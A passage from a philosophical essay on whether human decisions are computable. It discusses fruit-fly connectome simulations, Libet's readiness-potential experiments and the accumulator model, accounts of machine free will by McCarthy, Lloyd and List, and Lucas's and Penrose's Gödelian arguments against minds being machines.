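When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. The researchers made the program's sugar-sensing neurons fire at random moments with a fixed average rate, and this caused MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis, to fire. This alone proves little, because they had chosen the program's only adjustable value, 0.275 millivolts, so that sugar would make MN9 fire strongly. But when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result did depend on the fly's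 actual wiring.

They also used the program to predict what would happen if they activated each of 106 types of neuron by itself, and tested the predictions on flies bred so that light switched on the chosen neurons. The program predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis move, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 moved the proboscis. The program was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but one that always answered "no effect" would have been right about 92. It is more impressive that the program found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis.

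Some of the other predictions were surprising. The program predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. Biologists had thought these neurons helped attract flies to weak salt. The program was also tested on how flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons form many synapses with the same grooming neuron, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. The program predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

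Experiments supported 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 types above. The program did worst where the researchers had simplified most. Its neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas real neurons are often already active. It also leaves out hunger, learning and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. The program wrongly predicted that one neuron, Usnea, would not matter for feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea used one of these slow signals, and when they blocked the production of these chemicals in Usnea alone, the flies fed as poorly as if it had been silenced. A better program could include this mechanism, so the failure isn't evidence that the fly's behaviour can't be computed.

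### Giving the brain a body

Researchers have also simulated the fly's body. In 2025, a team at the Janelia research campus in Virginia published a virtual fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, an artificial neural network controls it after learning to imitate the recorded movements of real flies. The network does not copy the fly's wiring, so the virtual fly shows that a program can reproduce the movements, but not whether a simulation of the brain could.

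In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, said it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's own account, is more modest and describes a combination of Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the visual system and an existing virtual body. The brain model sends signals such as "turn" or "go forward" through a few neurons, and separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. The company's engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and what the fly sees hardly influences what it does.

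Other neuroscientists doubted that the wiring explained much of the simulated fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington, who connected a nematode worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly. After training, the virtual fly also walked, even though worms have no legs. Shiu, who now works for Eon, told the magazine that the company's fly was not a full copy. Similar doubts apply to the videos that enthusiasts made in September 2026, after the release of a male fly's wiring diagram. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the simulations whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a video game had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

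*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports a stricter test, which connected simulations of a female's and a male's entire nervous systems to virtual bodies without trained controllers. Sugar made the proboscis extend in every run. The legs of both flies resisted a push, and in the male a looming disc triggered the signal for take-off. But neither simulated nervous system could hold the body upright, walk on six legs or keep the fly stable in the air without engineered help. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its simulated neurons are as simple as Shiu's, so better models may do more. So far, there is evidence that simulations can reproduce a fly's reflexes, rhythms and commands, but not the coordination that most of its behaviour requires.

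Simulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The mammalian wiring diagrams that Dorkenwald and colleagues cite cover only pieces of brain. Eon says it plans to simulate a mouse brain next, but a mouse has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

### Why a physical process might be computable

The fly is only one case, but premise 3 is a general claim. Deutsch and Wolfram each gave reasons to believe it. Wolfram's version of the physical Church–Turing thesis assumes that a finite region of space holds only a finite amount of information, that information travels at a finite speed, and that space has finitely many dimensions.

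The argument from these assumptions resembles Turing's analysis of the clerk. A brain can be divided into tiny regions. If each region holds a finite amount of information, it has a finite number of possible states. If information travels at a finite speed, then over a short enough time a region's next state depends only on its own state and those of a finite number of neighbours. A finite table can therefore list the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, for every case, and a computer can apply the table to one region after another. The argument also assumes that the same table holds everywhere and at all times. A libertarian who thinks that free choices follow no laws would reject this assumption, even if Wolfram is right about information.

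Deutsch noticed that nineteenth-century physics does not fit an exact version of the thesis, because the quantities in that physics vary continuously. He proposed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to calculate, could simulate every finite physical system if quantum mechanics completely describes all of nature. An ordinary computer with a random element can do whatever a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. So if Deutsch is right, the thesis also holds for ordinary computers, to any chosen accuracy.

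Nobody has proved these assumptions. The thesis would fail if, for example, neurons depended on non-computable physics, as a few scientists have proposed.

### Accuracy and cost

Even if physics is computable, a simulation may be inaccurate or require too much computation. The mildest problem is that a computer must approximate continuous quantities. According to the exact solution of its equations, the neuron with 200 synapses should fire after 4.265 milliseconds. A program with steps of 1 millisecond makes it fire at 4, steps of 0.1 give 4.2, and steps of 0.01 give 4.26. Making the steps ten times shorter takes ten times as much calculation, but a programmer can get as close to the exact answer as necessary. Steps that are too long can cause significant errors. When Muñoz Arias used steps of 0.1 milliseconds for the virtual body, one version of the fly seemed to drift sideways purely because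 of calculation error.

Chaos is a harder problem because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so two brains that start almost alike may soon behave differently. If an error in some circuit doubles every 10 milliseconds, it doubles 100 times in a second, and each further second of accurate prediction requires knowing the starting state to about 30 more decimal places. A computer can store the extra digits, so chaos doesn't make the process uncomputable, but no instrument could measure a living brain that precisely.

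This doesn't matter here because, as with the radioactive atom, a simulation only has to get the probabilities right. It doesn't have to predict exactly what one fly will do for the next hour. Heat constantly disturbs the voltage of every neuron, and a program can imitate that disturbance with random numbers. The exception would be if the tiny differences came from a will such as Eddington imagined, rather than from noise.

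Quantum effects can make a system enormously harder to simulate. To describe n two-state particles whose states are linked, an ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large groups of linked particles, simulating it might be possible only in principle, or only on a quantum computer. Copying the exact state of a particular brain would also be impossible. Shiu's program leaves out quantum effects and still predicts how flies respond to sugar, which suggests that at least this behaviour doesn't depend on them.

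### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no such simulation of a human being can succeed. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out their reasoning. They say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to make software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that modeling complex systems in this way is mathematically impossible. They compare artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in every area, to a perpetual motion machine.

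They give two main reasons why complex systems are hard to model. Such a system's behaviour depends on its long history, not only on its last step or two, and averaging over that behaviour loses information. Any approximation will therefore "deviate exponentially from reality".

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have confused two claims. Even if nobody currently knows how to model the brain fully, it does not follow that nobody ever could. Here too he asks for a mathematical proof, and they offer none. They say that modelling complex systems would require a revolution in mathematics that leading physicists have ruled out, but Rapaport notes that people before Newton could have said the same about physics. He also points out that a complex systems textbook they cite calls such systems "algorithmic".

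His other reply is that they demand too much. Human drivers have accidents and people miss puns, so a machine could match human abilities without a perfect model of anything. It also would not have to work as a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond suitably throughout any conversation. That claim looks much weaker now that language models can pass for people in short conversations without emulating a brain.

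Rapaport is less convincing about exponential deviation. He takes it to be about computing time, and answers that even hard problems have some easy cases. It makes more sense as a point about chaos, to which the answer is that a simulation can diverge from the original and still have the same abilities. Dependence on history is no obstacle in itself either, since programs can store a record of past events.

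A fly is a complex system by any ordinary standard, and a crude model of its brain correctly predicted most of what researchers could test. But those tests concerned brief responses, and the model leaves out learning and hunger, through which a fly's history affects what it does. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that researchers have not begun the hard part, though they would still need a reason to think it impossible.

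### Turing's wager

Perhaps people follow rules that nobody could ever discover. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, even in a thousand years. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take over 600 million years. Some writers now call this argument Turing's wager, and conclude from it that nobody will work out a detailed mathematical model of the brain in any reasonable time.

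Turing was instead answering people who said that human behaviour cannot follow laws because nobody has found them. His program followed a rule at every step, but an observer who watched it for centuries might never find the rule. So failing to find laws behind someone's choices is poor evidence for or against such laws.

The wager is about inferring a program from the outside, which the fly researchers did not have to do because they could open the fly's head and map the connections between its neurons. This avoids much of the difficulty, but electron microscope images do not show how strongly a synapse acts or how hungry the fly was. Researchers still have to learn these things from experiments with living animals.

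Imitation also doesn't always require finding the original rule. The network that controls Janelia's virtual fly learned to walk from recordings of real flies, without anyone having to discover how a fly's nervous system controls walking. Most behaviour is more regular than Turing's example, which was unusually hard to imitate because an observer might be unable to use one answer to predict the next.

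### From a fly to a person

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If the running time of Shiu's program grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of human brain activity would take over six years on a single processor thread. Human neurons also have many more synapses each, and a realistic model would need more detail, so the simulation would take far longer. Using many processors could shorten the time, but a greater practical problem is that nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain.

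The fly simulation gives premise 3 limited support. Researchers turned the wiring of one nervous system into a program and correctly predicted some of the fly's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody had expected. We can only infer that the same could be done for a student who decides to try a proof by contradiction. The similarities between human and fly neurons support that inference, since both fire when their voltage crosses a threshold and they use many of the same chemicals. It would be odd if ordinary physics governed these cells in an insect but not in a person.

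A libertarian can accept all the results about flies, because few people think that a fly needs free will to stick out its proboscis. The program best predicts the behaviours that look most automatic, and it omits memory and changing internal states, on which deliberate human action depends heavily. But if free choices depart from physical law, they must do so somewhere in the brain, and nobody has shown where.

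## A voluntary finger movement

The fly experiments leave out deliberate action. One of the simplest examples is flicking a finger or wrist, which a healthy person can do whenever she likes and for no particular reason. Many people see this as plain evidence of free will. Since the 1980s, others have cited measurements of the same movement as evidence that free will is an illusion.

### Libet's experiment

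Before people move of their own accord, the voltage at the scalp changes slowly, sometimes starting more than a second before the movement. Neuroscientists call this change the readiness potential. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared its timing with when people become aware of wanting to move.

Six students took part, but one student's recordings were too poor to be of much use. Each student sat in a reclining chair and watched a spot of light circle a small screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After one full circle, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. In most sessions the researchers also asked the students to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act. Within a few seconds of moving, the student reported where the spot had been when the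 wish to move first appeared.

Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. A single recording is too noisy to show this potential clearly, so the researchers aligned the recordings of 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged the voltages before it. In other series, students reported when they felt they had actually moved, or when they felt a weak pulse delivered to the hand at a time the researchers knew.

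| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students had planned some of the movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student becomes aware of actually moving | 86 ms |

In a few series without planning, the potential began only about 270 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In the rest of the unplanned series, it began about 350 milliseconds before the students reported wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

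Libet later went further, writing that if the process starts unconsciously, "then conscious free will is not doing it", and that the findings might apply to all consciously intended acts (quoted in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, 2018). But he thought people could still consciously stop a movement in the last tenth or two of a second before it began.

The clock reports are inexact. On average, the students placed their movement 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the pulse 47 milliseconds before it arrived. These errors are too small to close a gap of 350 milliseconds, and correcting for the pulse error would widen it. But Libet believed that people could make larger errors. According to *Decoding time from space* (2026), he argued that people experience a touch about half a second after it happens and then mentally date it back to the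 right moment. If so, it is hard to be sure they date an urge correctly.

### Noise and a threshold

A more serious doubt concerns the 535 milliseconds. Libet assumed that the process that will produce the movement starts in the brain at that time. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggested that no specific process starts then.

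On their account, the participant knows that she is supposed to move sooner or later, which raises activity in her motor system to somewhere near the level that triggers a movement. Random fluctuations do the rest. The model keeps one number, x, for the level of activity. In each short time step Δt, x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The last term is noise. At each step the program draws a new random number ξ from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and c sets the size of the noise. When x reaches a threshold, the program triggers the movement. Apart from the noise, the model is much like one of the leaky neurons in the simulated fly.

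For example, let I = 0.1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with time in seconds and a threshold of 0.3. Without noise, x would rise to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and stay there, so the program would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.2. If x is at 0.25, the time step is 0.01 seconds and ξ is 1.5, the push and the leak together change x by (0.1 − 0.125) × 0.01 = −0.00025, and the noise adds 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.015. So x rises to 0.26475, still below the threshold. With these settings the program would take about seven seconds on average to move, but sometimes one second and sometimes twenty.

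Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's push, leak and threshold so that its waiting times matched those of their participants. With the same values, they averaged the model's activity before each threshold crossing and compared the result with the participants' readiness potential, from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement. The two curves had almost the same shape, and the model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. This is better evidence than a good fit to the waiting times alone, because they had not adjusted the values to match the brain recordings.

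### Why the average rises

Random noise can produce a smooth build-up because the researchers line up the recordings by the moment of movement and average them at each point before it. In the example, x is exactly 0.3 at the moment of movement in every trial, because the program moves only when x reaches that threshold. A hundredth of a second earlier, x must have been only slightly below 0.3, since it changes little in one step. Several seconds earlier, it could have been almost anywhere below the threshold, and its average was near 0.2. The average therefore climbs from about 0.2 to 0.3, even though no process aimed at the movement began at any point during the climb. At many other times x rose nearly as far and fell back, but the average excludes those times because no movement followed.

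Schurger and colleagues tested a prediction of the model in a second experiment. While participants waited for an urge to move, they sometimes heard an unpredictable click, which was their signal to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when it is already close to the threshold. A build-up that started well before the click did precede the fastest third of responses, but not the slowest third. Because the click was unpredictable, this build-up could not have been preparation for it.

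The threshold crossing also changes what Libet's result means. Schurger and colleagues treat the crossing as the decision to move now, and it comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before moving. If both figures are right, the brain had not already decided when the person became aware of wanting to move.

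### Later evidence

Researchers have since revised the model. The original used the simplest kind of noise, in which each random number is independent of the last. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) notes that real neural noise is correlated over time and explores how the model behaves with such noise. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* (2017) presents a related model in which activity settles into one of two states and noise occasionally pushes it into the other.

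Other results fit the model less easily. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others only when told to. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before a chosen skip, and more so than before an instructed one. The model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before each self-initiated action, so something in the brain might prepare the action after all, by reducing the noise.

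*Probing for intentions* (2025) concludes that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, which counts against reading it as a conscious plan. It also describes the potential's role in starting an action as still disputed.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to choices that matter. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of charities. In some trials the choice decided which charity got a real donation, and in others both got the same amount whatever the person chose. The usual readiness potential came before the choices that made no difference, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that did. If this result holds, Libet had no good reason to extend his conclusion to all consciously intended acts.

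### What a short program can match

The equation is easy to program, whether or not it describes what happens in the brain. With a random element such as Turing's roulette wheel, a few lines of code reproduce how long people wait and the average rise in brain activity before they move. One more line could reproduce the clock reports by drawing a time from a bell curve centered on −200 milliseconds. So, as far as anyone has measured, the freedom to move a finger at any moment gives people no ability that a program lacks.

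This does not prove that the participants lacked free will. The equation contains a noise term because nobody can say what causes each fluctuation, and a libertarian could suggest that free will sometimes causes the one that crosses the threshold. If it did so without changing the odds, the measurements would be the same. Someone could also hold that the free choice came earlier, when the participant agreed to sit in the chair and move at random. Libet's reading would not help the libertarian's case or weaken the programmer's, because a program can also start preparing a movement before it registers that it is about to move.

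Still, the task is a strange test of free will, because people usually care about free will when they have reasons to choose between. The researchers asked participants to have no reason for choosing one moment over another, and the participants then behaved much like a noisy circuit.

### Moving towards a goal

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that goals make a movement voluntary. In *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* (Suppes, 1994), he calls an object's movement voluntary if nobody can predict it from the laws of physics and the starting conditions, but someone who knows the object's goal can. For example, when his wife goes to buy milk, he can predict to within a few metres that she will stop at the grocery store. No physicist could work that out from the state of her body as she leaves the house. Traffic and stop lights will disturb her route, and she will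 keep correcting it according to what she sees.

Suppes regards this constant correction as strong evidence of free will. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether the world is deterministic, because no data could settle that question. But a delivery robot on the same errand would meet his definition too, because nobody could calculate from physics beforehand how it would dodge pedestrians, yet anyone who knew its destination could say where it would stop. Suppes accepts that even a household thermostat shows voluntary motion in a weak sense, although he doesn't consider it an ideal example, because only its parts move.

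He also argues that science will probably never explain human movement in detail without mentioning goals. He may be right, but a simulation only has to reach the shop as reliably as his wife does and vary its route about as much as she does.

### A program that compares its options

John McCarthy, one of the four authors of the Dartmouth proposal, described a kind of free will that some programs already have. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002), a decision has two stages. The program first lists the actions open to it and works out the consequences of each. It then carries out the one whose consequences it prefers. If Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone does action a in situation s, the rule for two actions is:

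Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action will leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so under the rule he takes the first. The student stuck on her proof could use the same rule. If she thinks the direct argument has a one in ten chance of working and a proof by contradiction has an even chance, she switches.

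The process is deterministic, but its first stage treats both actions as possible. McCarthy thought people feel free because they can observe themselves when they have identified their options but not yet chosen one. On his account, chess programs have free will but almost no animals do. A frog that catches a fly, for example, is only reacting to what it sees.

McCarthy's test concerns how a system works inside, so free will in his sense is not a capacity. His example is a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every position in a table of good moves. It plays exactly like a program that compares moves, yet he says it has no free will. When he wrote, programmers had made such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces, but a whole game has far too many positions for a table. A player who meets a position for the first time usually has to consider what each move would lead to, and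 computers can do that as well as people can.

### Predicting one's own decision

While someone is still comparing options, she usually doesn't know what she will decide. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that this ignorance is unavoidable, even for a deterministic decider.

His proof concerns programs that answer yes or no. Give every such program a number, and every question a number, and count a program that has not answered by a fixed time limit as having said no. All the decisions then form a table with no end, which might begin like this:

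| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose some method could predict any entry in this table within the same time limit. A programmer could then use it to build a contrarian. Given question 1, the contrarian predicts decider 1's answer and gives the opposite, which is no. Given question 2, it predicts decider 2's answer and says yes, and so on down the diagonal. If we ignore the moment spent swapping yes and no, it always answers within the limit, so it must have a row in the table, say row 50. But on question 50 it has to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, which is impossible. So the method cannot exist, and any method that predicts every decider correctly must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

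The proof concerns the number of steps in a calculation, not the time they take, so a faster computer could still announce someone's decision before she reached it. The proof is also consistent with particular people being predictable. For example, Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that he was choosing freely, while his wife already knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

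Decisions are still computable despite this result, because anyone can find any entry in the table by running the decider until it answers or the time runs out. Similarly, a clerk multiplying two long numbers doesn't know the answer until she has worked it out, but multiplication is still computable.

Lloyd also considers deciders with no time limit. No Turing machine can then fill in the whole table, because it would have to work out which deciders never reach an answer, which is the halting problem. But each row still contains only what one ordinary program does. The proof therefore does not support the claim that a person's free choices are uncomputable. It starts from the assumption that a Turing machine, with a random element if necessary, could simulate the decider.

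Lloyd thinks this unpredictability makes people feel free, and that a computer's operating system could have the same reason to believe in its own free will. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, think the feeling comes instead from knowing that one has a choice and must go on thinking to make it. Their account seems closer to ordinary experience, since people cannot predict their next sneeze either, and few think they sneeze freely. Blum and Blum define free will itself as the ability to violate physics, and conclude that nobody has it. They use "the exercise of free will" to mean choosing the option one believes to be best, which they say a suitable machine can do.

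### Free will as the best explanation

The philosopher Christian List thinks that definitions like Blum and Blum's are too strict. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) proposes three conditions. The system must act on goals and something like beliefs, have alternatives to choose from, and have intentions that make the difference to what it does. He says we should decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether its behaviour is best explained by supposing that it does.

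A deterministic program seems unable to meet the condition about alternatives, but List argues that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose we describe the student only as stuck on a proof and familiar with two methods. Many detailed brain states fit that description, and some lead her to carry on while others lead her to switch. So both choices are possible for her as a person who thinks and decides, even if each exact state of her neurons allows only one.

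List does not go as far as McCarthy. He says a chess computer has no free will, because a simple rule that maps each position to the next explains its play just as well as goals and choices do. More complicated systems might have free will if nobody can, in practice, explain their behavior without mentioning goals and choices. The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela thinks some already do. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he applied List's conditions to an imaginary assassin drone and to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to set itself goals and carry out plans in the game Minecraft. He concluded that both have "functional free will", although this does not imply that they are conscious.

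One difficulty is that explanations can improve. If engineers found a simple rule behind everything Voyager does, Voyager would seem to lose its free will without changing, much as a machine might on Proudfoot's reading of Turing. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of choices may only be evidence of free will, and that evidence can mislead.

A libertarian will object that List and Martela answer a different question. If a die has already landed under a cup, someone who describes it only as "a die under a cup" can say it might show any number, but it shows only one. Similarly, the student's two choices both look possible only because the description leaves out most of the facts about her. Libertarians want to know whether she could have chosen differently if all those facts had been the same. Martela sets that question aside, since he distinguishes functional free will from a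 "physical" kind in which intentions alter chains of physical causes.

The objection is fair, because someone who doubts that people can really do otherwise will not be reassured that it is useful to talk as if they can. But it does not identify anything the student could do that a program could not. When her reasons clearly favour a proof by contradiction, a program that compares the likely results will choose it too. Some libertarians think freedom matters most when the reasons are evenly balanced, but in those cases a program with a random element can choose each option as often as she does.

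## The mathematician and the Gödel sentence

A random element helps little, however, when only one answer is correct. The best-known argument that people can reliably find answers that no program could find is about mathematics. It starts from a theorem that Gödel published in 1931 and concludes that a mathematician can recognise truths that she could not reach by following any algorithm.

### How to build a Gödel sentence

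A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check whether a proof obeys them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

Gödel began by giving every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2 and 1. A logician can combine these into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Checking whether the number y stands for a proof of the formula numbered x is then a calculation, and a formula of arithmetic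 can express it.

The next step is to make a sentence refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank, as in "__ is even". Let D(n) be the number of the sentence someone gets by taking formula n and writing the number n in its blank. Now consider this formula:

"No number stands for a proof of sentence D(__)."

The formula "No number stands for a proof of sentence D(__)" has its own number, say m. Writing m in the blank gives the sentence "No number stands for a proof of sentence D(m)". D(m) is the number of the sentence produced by writing m in the blank of formula m, which is this same sentence. The sentence therefore amounts to the claim that it has no proof. This is the Gödel sentence of the system F, or G(F) for short.

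G(F) is the claim that F has no proof of G(F). If F proved G(F), some number would stand for the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then also prove the negation of G(F), so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. A consistent F can prove that 1 does not stand for a proof of G(F), that 2 does not, and so on for each number, but it cannot prove that no number does. By Gödel's second theorem, it also cannot prove its own consistency.

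### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has five steps.

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. The sentences it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
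3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. She can therefore do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same is true of every other machine, so no machine can do everything she can.

Lucas allowed the machine a random element, such as a count of radium atoms that have decayed in the last half-minute. But it could select only among steps that the rules permit, because a machine that took any step at random would soon "prove" falsehoods. Lucas thought he had removed perhaps the most compelling argument against freedom, that science requires us to regard people as automata, but he did not claim to have proved that people are free.

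Step 1 is reasonable if the machine never withdraws what it has said, and step 2 is Gödel's theorem. Most critics have attacked step 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent. A machine can prove this conditional too. The logician Solomon Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that even Peano arithmetic proves it. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent.

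Sometimes the mathematician clearly doesn't know whether F is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has found an exception. Suppose nobody has found a proof either. Let F be Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom. If there is an exception, a calculation in F would contradict the extra axiom, so F is inconsistent. If there is no exception, all of F's axioms are true and F is consistent. So to see that G(F) is true, she would have to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Gödel's reasoning doesn't help her with that.

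Lucas accepted that consistency needs a separate argument, and he thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency. He argued that they withdraw contradictions when they notice them and, unlike an inconsistent system, don't accept every statement. He also said people have to assume they are consistent to think at all. These are good reasons to trust ordinary arithmetic, but weaker reasons to believe that everything a person might ever accept is consistent. Gottlob Frege was among the most careful logicians of his time, yet the system he designed as a foundation for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent.

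A program could also accept a system on informal evidence. For example, its programmer might have it accept any set of axioms that mathematicians have used for fifty years without finding a contradiction. It would then assert the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic for much the same reason many people do.

### Mistakes and second thoughts

Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not use that sentence against it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. He also considered a machine with a rule that hides its inconsistency, such as rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He called this special pleading, because the validity of a form of argument cannot depend on whether its conclusion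 is convenient. That seems sound as advice on how to reason, but the machine is supposed to match what people do, and people sometimes reject an argument only because they dislike its conclusion.

Turing had answered a similar objection in 1950. If a machine has to answer yes or no to questions about what other machines will do, it will answer some wrongly or not at all. But Turing pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free from such limits. He thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that someone who finds a question that defeats one machine has not defeated every machine, since another might answer it correctly.

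Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat every machine at once. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and Lucas then has to find only one thing that this machine can't do. He is right that the named machine still fails even if another machine can do that thing. But his opponent could name a machine that makes human mistakes, and Lucas would then have to show that people avoid mistakes that every machine must make.

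Corrections make more difference than Lucas allowed. Suppose a program is asked whether a certain Turing machine ever stops. It answers "no" at once, then runs the machine, and changes its answer to "yes" if the machine stops. Its final answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. This does not make the halting function computable, because nobody watching the program can tell whether a "no" is final.

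Lucas discussed a related idea from the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine accepts unproved statements for the time being and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows rules, so one can construct a Gödel sentence for it. But Gödel's proof applies when a machine could list the statements that the system accepts, as Lucas says in a note. If a program can withdraw statements, there may be no way for a machine to list the ones that the program will never withdraw. A mathematician who sometimes finds errors in her own proofs is more like such a program than like a formal system.

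### Not knowing which machine one is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's theorem that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

Suppose the student's mathematical ability comes from a program containing a hundred billion adjustable numbers. Someone prints out the program, works out the corresponding formal system F, and hands her G(F). She sees only an immensely long statement about whole numbers. To know that it is true, she would have to know that the program will never contradict itself, and she has no way to check. She is in the same position as with Goldbach's conjecture. So step 3 of Lucas's argument may be false of the system that matches her, even if it is true of simpler systems.

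Lucas would say that his opponent must specify a particular machine and stick to it. That is a fair rule for a debate, but the student could be a machine even if nobody ever specified which one.

### Penrose's first argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Replying to nine commentators on the second book, Penrose (1996) recalled that he had been close to believing that thought is computation until he learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a Cambridge lecture course. His basic argument concerns sound algorithms, meaning those that never establish anything false.

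1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm A.
2. They convince one another by steps that anyone with the training can understand, so they could know what A is and see that it is sound.
3. They could then construct A's Gödel sentence and see that it is true.
4. A cannot establish that sentence.
5. Therefore mathematicians do not follow any such algorithm.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 support a weaker conclusion, that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose remarked that none of his nine commentators disputed this. To reach step 5 he also needs step 2, which confuses a proof with the process of finding it. A proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction takes about ten lines, and a student can check each one, but it might take many books to describe what made someone think of trying a contradiction. Feferman, who also finds a computational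 model of the mind extremely implausible, says that mathematicians discover proofs through a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration. A machine could, in principle, check only the finished proof.

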